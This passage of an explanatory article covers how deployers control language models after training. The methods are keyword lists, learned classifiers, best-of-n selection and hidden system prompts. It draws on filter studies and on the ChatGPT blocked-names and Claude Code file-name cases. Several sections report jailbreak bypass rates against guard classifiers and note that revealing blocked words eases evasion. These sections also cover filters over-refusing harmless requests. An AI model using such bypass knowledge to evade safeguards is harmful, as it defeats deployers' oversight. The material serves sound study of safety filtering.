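# Keyword filters, output selection and hidden instructions as controls on deployed language models

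## Three ways to control a language model after training

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of its behaviour comes from training. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on more specific data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to give the kinds of answer that people ranked higher, according to the *Glossary* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three stages change the parameters, which then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

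After training, the company that offers the model to users, here called the deployer, can control what they get without changing the model's parameters. It can check the user's input or the model's output against a list of forbidden words. It can have the model write several answers and show only one. Or it can add instructions that the model reads but the user doesn't see.

### The path of one message

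Suppose a customer asks a computer shop's support chatbot how to kill a process that has frozen a laptop. An input filter usually checks the question first. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a filtering layer called Guardrails with its Bedrock model service. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, all the rules that the deployer has switched on check the message in parallel, and if any of them blocks it, the customer gets a prewritten refusal and the deployer pays for the check but not for the model. Microsoft runs a similar system around the OpenAI models it hosts. A blocked prompt there produces an error code, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, and the shop's own software has to supply the message to the customer.

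The benefit of an input filter depends on what comes after it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested a layer of checks around a small open model with 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. With every check running, 0.25% of the prompts drew an unsafe answer and the average request took 297 milliseconds. Without the input check, these figures rose to 6.75% and 4,008 milliseconds, because many more requests went on to generation and the later checks. Removing only the output check changed nothing, but HarmBench consists mainly of openly harmful requests, so it barely tests that check.

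If the message passes, the deployer's software assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it writes. The window is separate from the training data, and Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Besides the one sentence the shop's customer typed, it may hold earlier turns of the conversation (which the software sends again with each new message), passages retrieved from the shop's manuals, and a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The shop's system prompt might tell the model to act as the shop's assistant, keep to questions about computers and avoid naming competitors. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text, averaging about 3.5 English characters each), so there is plenty of room for such text.

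OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, separates hidden instructions by who wrote them. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages come from the company building the application, and both take priority over what the user types. Users may not know that either exists. Developers may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system message, so some of the text can be hidden from the deployer too. Text can also be added later in the conversation, as when some Claude models receive an automatic note of how much of the context window remains after each tool call. Hidden context injection is the wider term for any text that the deployer adds out of the user's sight, whether at the start, midway or by rewriting the request.

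Then the model generates an answer, one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If "restart" has an 80% chance and "close" a 20% chance at T = 1, then T = 0.5 makes the split about 94 to 6, and T = 2 makes it about 67 to 33. Each drawn token becomes part of the context for the next, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

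Answers to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and so should give identical answers. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the result. On a shared server, that order varies with how many other requests are running. Software that fixed the order made all 1,000 answers the same, but it was slower. Some deployers can't lower the temperature at all. According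 to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that model, launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0. A customer may therefore get a different answer from the one a deployer saw when testing the same prompt.

Output selection is possible because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A deployer can request several answers and return the one ranked highest by a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. This method is called best-of-n. The deployer can also discard unsafe answers before ranking the rest. Filters can also check each answer separately. If an application requests three answers from Microsoft's service and one fails the check, the service marks that one as filtered and returns the other two. If there is only one answer, an output filter can replace it with a stock message or blank out the offending part.

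Many chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, which complicates filtering. Microsoft's service sends each segment when it is ready and stops when it detects filtered content, but by then the user has read the beginning. If the filter is down or too slow, the service sends the answer unfiltered, with an error notice in the accompanying data that the chatbot operator's software has to look for.

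### How the controls differ from training

A system prompt works because developers train models to follow a deployer's instructions, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. An added instruction makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't guarantee any of them. A word filter is ordinary code that acts whenever its pattern appears, regardless of how the model was trained. Output selection can only choose among candidates the model wrote, so if they are all bad, the user gets a bad answer or a refusal.

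### String matching and learned classifiers

A keyword filter compares characters. The simplest kind looks for a listed string anywhere in the text. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, the manual for one such filter, gives the example of "foo" matching "foobar". A shop that listed "kill" under this rule would block its customer's question about the frozen laptop, along with any message containing "skill" or "overkill". Whole-word matching requires a boundary, such as a space or a punctuation mark, on both sides of the word. It doesn't block "skill", but it also misses "killing" unless the shop lists that word too. Many filters ignore capitalization. LiteLLM, a gateway that relays requests between applications and models, ignores it in its ready-made lists, where it matches single words as whole words and phrases as substrings.

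Regular expressions describe patterns in text. The expression `\bkill(s|ed|ing)?\b` matches only the whole words "kill", "kills", "killed" and "killing". Regular expressions work best on text with a fixed format, and LiteLLM supplies patterns for email addresses, credit card numbers and US Social Security numbers. They don't help with the frozen laptop, because "kill" appears there as a whole word with a harmless meaning. LiteLLM lets deployers add exception phrases for such cases, so the shop could exempt "kill a process", but it would need another exception for "kill the task".

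A match can trigger several actions:

- Blocking rejects the message or withholds the answer.
- Masking replaces the matched text with a placeholder, so that the model receives a tag where the customer's email address stood.
- Rerouting sends the request elsewhere. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to Claude Fable 5, under 5% of sessions by Anthropic's count, get their answer from an older model, Opus 4.8.
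- Logging records the match and changes nothing, which lets a deployer see what a new rule would have blocked before enforcing it.

Logging a harmful prompt does not block it. Zhou and colleagues ran the same input checks on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, first enforcing the rejections and then only recording them. Without enforcement, the share of harmful requests that the whole system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, while the share of harmless requests it refused changed little, from 10.0% to 9.5%.

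A learned classifier is a separate model trained to score text for a property such as harmfulness. Microsoft's classifiers grade text at one of four severity levels in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and the deployer chooses the level at which blocking begins. Because a classifier takes context into account, it may be able to tell text about a frozen program from a threat. It also handles altered text better than a word list, which needs a separate entry for each spelling and translation. A 2025 upgrade of Amazon's classifiers covers typing errors and up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). PromptGate advises against using a word list to keep a chatbot off a broad topic like politics.

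The word list has the advantage of being predictable. Anyone who has it can work out exactly what it will block and why, which nobody can do by reading a classifier's parameters. Many systems use both. The input check in *SAFESHIELD* first admits any message that fits a list of known harmless patterns, then rejects any other message that a pattern rule or a classifier flags.

### Accuracy, bypass and transparency

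A filter's accuracy depends on two kinds of error. The filter can treat a harmless text as harmful (a false positive), as with the question about the laptop, or let a harmful text through (a false negative). Loosening a rule usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and a single accuracy figure may not show which kind of error a filter makes. For output selection and hidden instructions, accuracy means how often the control produces the result the deployer wanted.

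Ease of bypass is how little effort it takes to get a result the control was meant to prevent. Researchers often express it as an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that still get an unsafe answer (such as the 0.25% and 6.75% in the *SAFESHIELD* experiment). The rate applies only to the attacks tested. A determined person who can try again after each refusal may succeed much more often than a fixed list of prompts does.

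A control is transparent to users if they can find out that it exists, that it acted on their message, and what the rule was. A blocked message at least shows that something happened. Output selection leaves no visible trace because users never see the rejected candidates, and a hidden instruction leaves none unless the model or the deployer reveals it. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules in its own consumer products, including when it adapts behaviour through system messages. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it.

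Openness can also make a control easier to bypass. PromptGate's error message names the word that triggered it, which helps developers find mistakes but shows other users which word to avoid. PromptGate notes that this leaks the list of blocked words.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

A filter with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a message, if harmful messages are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones.

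| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, or 0.9%. The filter still classifies 99.0% of all messages correctly, but overall accuracy is close to useless here because a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. Catching the last ten harmful messages would raise the share of correct flags only to about 1% (100 of 10,099). Raising it substantially requires a lower false-positive rate, which would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the flags to be correct.

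A base rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some serious problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. The German technology site heise online, in *ChatGPT*, gives the company's estimate that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, indicate a problem such as psychosis or mania. The arithmetic of detecting these messages is the same as for harmful ones, although "harmful" is the wrong word for messages from people who may need help.

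Test results can look much better than this because test sets are usually balanced. *SAFESHIELD* blocked 88.0% of 200 harmful prompts and allowed 89.5% of 200 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its blocks were correct. At the same rates, it would stop 88 harmful messages and roughly 105,000 harmless ones out of the million messages above, and fewer than one block in a thousand would be correct. Ordinary traffic may well be easier to classify than a test set, so the real figure could be better. Small tests also can't measure the low error rates that matter at this scale. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages has about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

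False alarms matter more when the filter refuses requests than when it only logs them. Ten thousand mistaken refusals leave ten thousand customers with a frozen laptop and no answer, while the same number of log entries takes up some of a reviewer's time.

### Why deployers use them anyway

Speed is a large part of these controls' appeal. Microsoft says that a new term on a blocklist, which can hold 10,000 terms, takes effect in around five minutes. Changing a system prompt only requires editing text. Fine-tuning requires new data and checks that the model hasn't become worse at something else, and a company that rents its model may not be able to do it. Anthropic, for example, does not currently offer fine-tuning through its Claude interface.

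Word lists are also fast and cheap to run. PromptGate reports that checking a message against 100 words takes about 10 microseconds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters and regular expressions as free, while classifier-based content filters cost about €0.26 per 1,000 units of text. Output selection and hidden instructions cost more to run, because the model has to generate every extra candidate and every hidden instruction takes up space in the context window, but neither needs a training run. A deployer can reverse any of the three controls by deleting the rule, which restores the old behaviour apart from the usual variation in sampling.

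Filter lists are easy to change, but mistakes can go unnoticed. In PromptGate, a project's word list replaces the company-wide list instead of adding to it, so a team that blocks one competitor's name may unblock every internal codename. In LiteLLM, if a custom list is stored in a place the software does not accept, its category runs with no rules, and the only sign is a line in the startup log.

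## Keyword lists compared with learned classifiers in the BlenderBot experiments

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) measured how well word lists, learned classifiers and several kinds of retraining reduced harmful output from BlenderBot, a chatbot for open-ended conversation. BlenderBot had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and a smaller set of conversations between paid workers. Its training included no safety measures, so the filters had to prevent nearly all harmful output.

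### Banning words during generation

Xu and colleagues applied two word lists while the model was writing, one from ParlAI, Facebook's dialogue software, and the other from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). BlenderBot wrote its replies by beam search, which extends several partial replies at once (ten in this case) and keeps the most probable. The software ruled out any continuation that contained a listed word or phrase, so the model had to finish the reply some other way. The user still got an answer, which avoids the main annoyance of blocking.

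To test the lists, Xu and colleagues gave the model 2,000 excerpts from Reddit conversations and ran an older safety classifier over its replies. The classifier flagged 10.0% of replies with no list in place, 9.1% with the ParlAI list and 7.9% with the CMU list. On 2,000 excerpts from politer conversations, the flagged share stayed close to 1.8%. The lists worked as designed, since the share of replies containing a word from the ParlAI list fell from 1.7% to zero. But banning those words could have lowered the flagged share by at most about 1.7 percentage points, because the other flagged replies didn't contain them.

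The lists also did almost no harm to conversation quality. A standard measure of overlap with human-written replies fell from 0.182 to 0.181. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model was still composing unsafe replies entirely from permitted words, and they dropped the lists before the human ratings. The comparison with the classifiers is therefore somewhat indirect, because people rated the classifiers but not the lists, which were scored using a classifier.

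### Classifiers and adversarial conversations

The new classifiers had 256 or 622 million parameters. They were trained on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks, 8,000 offensive messages collected for dialogue research, and 16,000 that workers wrote to fool an earlier classifier. In the finished system, the classifier checked both the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the chatbot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, picked at random. For example, when a user described stealing from people in a park, the chatbot offered to talk about Cheetos.

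Xu and colleagues then paid workers to chat with the bots and goad them into saying something unsafe. About 40% of the messages in the resulting 5,784 conversations were offensive, and a third of the offensive messages came from the bots. The workers improved with practice. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, and also rose from one conversation to the next.

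Xu and colleagues used most of these conversations to train another classifier and held back 180 for the final test. Each version of BlenderBot wrote the next reply in those 180 conversations, and three people judged whether each reply was safe. Other raters saw one conversation with a filtered version and one with the unfiltered version, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. The last column below shows how often each version changed the subject when people chatted with it normally.

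| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies in the adversarial test | Raters who preferred it to the unfiltered version | Subject changes in normal chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | – | – |
| Older classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| New classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Topic classifier only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
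| The same, plus topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

The topic classifier steered the chatbot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating, even when nobody had said anything offensive. It was the only filter in the table that made the chatbot significantly less appealing. The other filters' differences from an even split could be due to chance. So the best classifiers made BlenderBot much safer without measurably reducing engagingness, and the one trained on adversarial conversations also changed the subject least often in normal chat. Subject changes are only a rough guide to false positives, since some may have been justified.

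The 94.4% probably overstates how well that classifier works, because its training conversations came from the same exercise as the test. The difference between 94.4% and 96.6% is four conversations out of 180, too few to show that the topic classifier helped. All the raters were English speakers in the United States.

Xu and colleagues also tried building the new classifier's judgments into the model by retraining BlenderBot to change the subject wherever the classifier would have intervened. Raters found 75.6% of the retrained model's replies safe, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier ran as a separate filter. But a user who downloads an open model can't simply delete the retraining, as they could a separate filter.

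### Offensive text made of ordinary words

In one transcript, a user wrote that women belong in the home, and the unfiltered BlenderBot answered, "They sure do." No usable keyword list could ban any of the words in that reply, which is offensive only because of the message before it. A keyword filter that checks one message at a time can't take the earlier message into account. It could block the user's message instead, but only by listing words like "women" or "home".

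A classifier can read the earlier turns of a conversation, but this helped less than adding adversarial conversations to its training data. On the adversarial conversations, the new classifier scored 60.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls both when a filter misses unsafe messages and when it flags safe ones. Adding adversarial conversations to the training data, while still showing the classifier one message at a time, raised this to 78.3. Letting it see the earlier turns added another 2.5 points. The classifier still failed on some plainly worded questions. When asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, BlenderBot called this a tough question and said it wasn't sure, and the classifier let the reply through.

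Banning words did little to reduce toxic output from another model, OpenAI's GPT-2. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had it continue each one 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Their word filter set the model's probability of writing any word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero. This lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 88% to 81% for toxic openings and from 48% to 43% for harmless ones.

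*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested a learned classifier with the same openings on a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The software generated up to four continuations, stopped at the first one that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless, and otherwise returned the least toxic of the four. This cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 87% to 31% for toxic openings and from 44% to 5% for harmless ones. The two models differ, but they started from nearly the same rates, so the comparison is fairly good. The classifier reduced the chance of a toxic continuation by between two thirds and nine tenths, compared with about a tenth for the word ban.

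Perspective API scored the text in both experiments, and it may miss some of the same things as the classifier that Welbl and colleagues used as their filter, so they also had people rate some of the text. The raters agreed that the filtered text was less toxic. They also found that, after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic were harmless.

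Word bans can have a larger effect than this. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) tests adding a banned-word list to a method for steering Meta's Llama 2 away from toxic text. At the method's lightest setting, the list cut the rate of toxic output on a hard set of openings from 94% to 50%. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, from 5.7 to 14.2. This is probably because many of the banned words are ordinary English words, and the model writes awkwardly without them. BlenderBot's lists, by contrast, did little harm and brought little benefit.

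### Harmless text that names a group

Word lists also remove a lot of harmless text. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, leaves out every page that contains any word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted a sample of 100,000 excluded pages by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

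Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to coincide with removal. In a sample of 50 excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. This can happen because the list includes "sex" and whole-word matching treats a hyphen as a boundary, so "same-sex marriage" would trigger the filter. A harmless file name, HERMES.md, set off a string rule in Claude Code in the same way.

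The list also removed text unevenly by dialect. It excluded 42% of the pages that a statistical model classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. These percentages would not carry over to a chatbot, because a web page is longer than a chat message and so is more likely to contain a listed word. The bias would probably run in the same direction, though, since it depends on which words are on the list and who uses them.

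Learned classifiers make a milder version of the same mistake. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man". The classifiers learn from online comments, where words for minorities appear unusually often in abuse, so they treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained one model only on the least toxic 22% of C4. Of its continuations that Perspective API still rated as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

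### Which groups lose most

Welbl and colleagues also measured how filtering the training data affects a model's ability to write about different people. Their measure was loss, which is lower the better the model predicts each next token of a text. Filtering raised the loss for everyone, but by different amounts:

- Text about Hispanic Americans suffered most among the ethnic groups, although the unfiltered model had predicted it better than text about any other group.
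- Text about female actors suffered more than text about male actors. Before filtering, the two had been practically equal (3.414 and 3.412).
- African American English suffered more than White-aligned English, and the unfiltered model had already been worse at it (5.53 against 4.77).

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern for African American English and mentions of minorities, and their evidence included human ratings of the text. They traced the pattern to accidental correlations in the data used to train toxicity classifiers.

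Filtering a model's output instead of its training data seemed much fairer. With the four-candidate filter, the loss rose by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group. Welbl and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because loss can barely register the harm that an output filter does. Suppose that the filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. Then the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

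−ln(ε) / n

A filter that suppressed nine out of ten sentences about female actors would have ε = 0.1. On a 20-token sentence, the loss could rise by at most 2.30 / 20, or about 0.115, which is 3% of its original value. Someone checking only the loss would miss that the chatbot had almost stopped talking about these women. Deployers therefore have to count the sentences an output filter rejects for each group to find out whether it treats groups unequally.

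### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Commercial filters are now mostly learned classifiers, with word lists as an optional extra. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* tests the filters on three large cloud platforms as they stood before March 10, 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and advertises them in the article, so it benefits if the platforms' built-in filters look inadequate. Unit 42 also withheld the platforms' names, which makes the results hard to check. With every filter at its strictest setting, the test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 harmful ones, all of them jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that had worked before.

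Academic tests mostly use open models that anyone can run as a filter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four of these with general-purpose language models doing the same job, averaging results over several public test sets. Its prompts differ from Unit 42's, so the two halves of this table cannot be compared.

| Filter | Harmless text flagged | Harmful text missed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 0.1% | 47% | Unit 42 |
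| Platform 2 | 0.6% | 9% | Unit 42 |
| Platform 3 | 13.1% | 7% | Unit 42 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | *Safety-Flag* |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | *Safety-Flag* |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | *Safety-Flag* |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | *Safety-Flag* |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | *Safety-Flag* |

Platform 2 did far better overall than Platform 3 because it caught almost as many harmful prompts and blocked about a twentieth as many harmless ones. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. The harmless set deliberately included innocent uses of words like "kill" and "drugs", but the seven harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were all requests to review computer code. A shop using Platform 1 or 2 could probably have answered its customer about the frozen laptop.

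Platform 1's 47% miss rate comes from Unit 42's count of 65 blocked prompts out of 123, which leaves 58 misses. Elsewhere the article gives 51 misses, which would make the rate 41%. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single prompt, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. If these figures are right and 100 messages in a million are harmful, Platform 1 would catch 53 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, while Platform 3 would catch 93 and raise 131,000. Even for Platform 1, the most permissive of the three, about 19 in 20 alarms would be false.

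Filters do worse on specialist subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) sets each filter to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, then counts how many harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law it catches. Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% overall and only 21.4% of the medical ones. The first version of Llama Guard caught slightly more overall, 37.8%. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts, and the best classified 85.3% correctly.

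*Safety-Flag* and Young test general safety, while *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an academic audit, tests hate speech detection in five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It finds that they both flag harmless content and miss hate speech. Settings may explain some bad results, such as those in the consultancy Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, where two tools flagged every prompt and a third flagged none. These testers each chose their own prompts and thresholds, whereas China's national standard for AI services sets numerical targets for wrongly refused and wrongly answered questions.

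None of these tests ran a plain word list on the same prompts, so the case against word lists still rests largely on the experiments of 2020 and 2021. A 2026 study by Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, comes close. They tested filters that keep a Japanese chatbot about export controls on topic. They call keyword filters easy to evade but measured only semantic filters, which convert a question into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

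Some of these semantic filters were also sensitive to individual words. A trained classifier refused 98% of off-topic questions that contained one random term from the export rules, but only 51% of those that contained five. A simpler filter, which measured how far a question was from the average export-control question, refused at least 98.5% throughout, but its refusals fell to 9% when a different model did the conversion.

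### A limit on filters weaker than the model

Even a better classifier may not catch every harmful prompt. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

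This theorem rules out any guarantee that an input filter using much less computing power than the model will work for every model. It doesn't show how often a filter misjudges what ordinary users type, because the proof relies on deliberately constructed harmful prompts and requires only that one suitable model exist. It also doesn't apply to filters with about as much computing power as the model. The title of an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), states a philosophical conclusion that goes well beyond what the theorem establishes about imperfect but useful filters.

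Ball and colleagues have a second, separate theorem for filters applied to the model's answer. It covers even filters with more computing power than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognize. Their example is a long business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain kinds of customer. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognize.

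In practice, small filters fail well before they reach any theoretical limit. Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 jailbreak prompts on two small filters, and 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% past a small version of ShieldGemma. Disguising the prompts raised these rates to as much as 88% and 92%. Output filters did better in Unit 42's test, although the model's own refusals left few prompts for them to catch. With the input filters switched off, the model refused 109 of the 123 harmful prompts, and the three platforms' output filters stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14.

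## Exact-string rules in ChatGPT and Claude Code

Long after the BlenderBot experiments, OpenAI and Anthropic both used exact-string rules in their main products, though for narrower jobs than catching offensive language. OpenAI wanted to keep certain people's names out of ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic wanted to recognize requests from rival software. Exact-string rules seem well suited to these jobs because a person's name or a file name has a fixed spelling. Both rules matched the intended strings, but they also affected people they weren't meant for.

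### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". The answer broke off, ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", and the chat ended. Within days, users had found five more names that did the same: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt was enough to trigger the error, even in the middle of a conversation.

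Several tests suggested that the errors came from a filter on ChatGPT's output, not from anything the model had learned. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses the models, or in the Playground, where developers test them. The obstacle was therefore almost certainly in the ChatGPT product. 404 Media also reports that ChatGPT gave the same error when asked to read "David Mayer" from a backwards spelling. That prompt didn't contain the string, so the filter must have caught it in the answer.

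Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, described how ChatGPT handled his name in an essay for *The Atlantic*, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). When he asked who had founded the center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it, it started again and then stopped, sometimes just before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it. Answers that gave the name in a slightly different form went through, as expected from a rule that only compares characters.

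The timing is probably uneven because ChatGPT, like Microsoft's service, shows answers while the model is still writing them, and an exact rule can't match a name until the name is complete. Zittrain repeats a common guess that OpenAI checks answers as they appear because holding every answer back would delay the great majority that are harmless.

### Why those six names

OpenAI told Zittrain that the list was tiny. It said that it might leave out a name because of a privacy request or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person. It wouldn't discuss any individual case with him except his own, so the reasons for most of the others are guesses, though some are good ones:

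- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline.
- Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that never existed. He told 404 Media that he hadn't sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him.
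- Guido Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority. He had publicized his requests that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from using his personal information.
- David Faber may be the CNBC reporter, whom Mind Matters lists as the most prominent person of that name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* found no known reason for the block and suggests another request under European privacy law.
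- Zittrain had never complained. As he understands it, OpenAI spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023, and whatever ChatGPT made up about him persuaded the checker to add him.
- David Mayer was a mistake. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name.

OpenAI removed the Mayer block within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that ChatGPT could write the name by Tuesday, December 3, while the other five names still stopped it.

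Before OpenAI explained itself, users tried to work out the rule from the examples and mostly failed. Some suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, had arranged the block, but there was no evidence for this. Others noticed that *The New York Times* cites work by both Turley and Zittrain in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit and got no errors. Ars Technica found that Mark Walters's name didn't trigger the filter either, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

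When The Independent asked ChatGPT for the cause, the response was an unhelpful list of possibilities: "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". The model probably had no more information about the filter than the user did, because the filter acted only on text the model had already written.

### What a name filter can guarantee

The filter was a patch from early 2023, and OpenAI told Zittrain that something more refined was on its to-do list. Techdirt argues that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats but is neither scalable nor sensible. It is a better emergency measure than Techdirt suggests, because OpenAI had 28 days to satisfy Hood, and further training or a hidden instruction would only have made the false claim less likely. Zittrain calls the filter coarse but accepts that no gentler method is certain to remove a particular word, because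 language models are too unpredictable.

However, the filter guarantees only that the word will not appear. It blocked the true statement that Hood was a whistleblower along with the false claim about prison. The model could still make the false claim without using his name. The filter also did not cover the API, where customers could still have received the claim unless OpenAI had also corrected the model.

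The filter also didn't distinguish between people with the same name. Ars Technica points out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes one of them. ChatGPT would have refused the whole task. A learned classifier might have recognized the class list as harmless, but it would also have let through some false claims about Hood.

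OpenAI has since published a procedure, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, for people who want their details kept out of ChatGPT's answers. Applicants have to prove their identity, provide links to the chats in question and explain why the information should be removed. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against the public interest, including whether the information is accurate and whether it concerns their public role. This is a much more careful decision than a spot check of a few professors, but OpenAI informs only the applicant, so other users may not know that an answer leaves something out.

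Zittrain wants companies to disclose each intervention of this kind, because these decisions can involve social and moral judgments as well as technical ones. He points to Lumen, a public database at his center that records changes to Google Search resulting from copyright and certain other legal demands. Lumen does not yet cover privacy requests, which he calls complicated. Publicly naming the people who made those requests would undo much of the privacy they sought.

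### How a file name changed a bill

In April 2026, a string rule in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost a user money. Claude Code reads and edits a software project on the user's instructions. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a limited amount of use. That month, Anthropic stopped letting them use this allowance through other companies' agent programs, such as the open-source OpenClaw. To use Claude with those programs, they now had to pay by the amount used, either through the API or through a system called extra usage.

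Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* explains that such agents can run day and night and use far more tokens than an ordinary chat. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for that kind of use and wanted to give its limited computing capacity to customers of its own products. To enforce the rule, Anthropic needed to identify which program a request came from.

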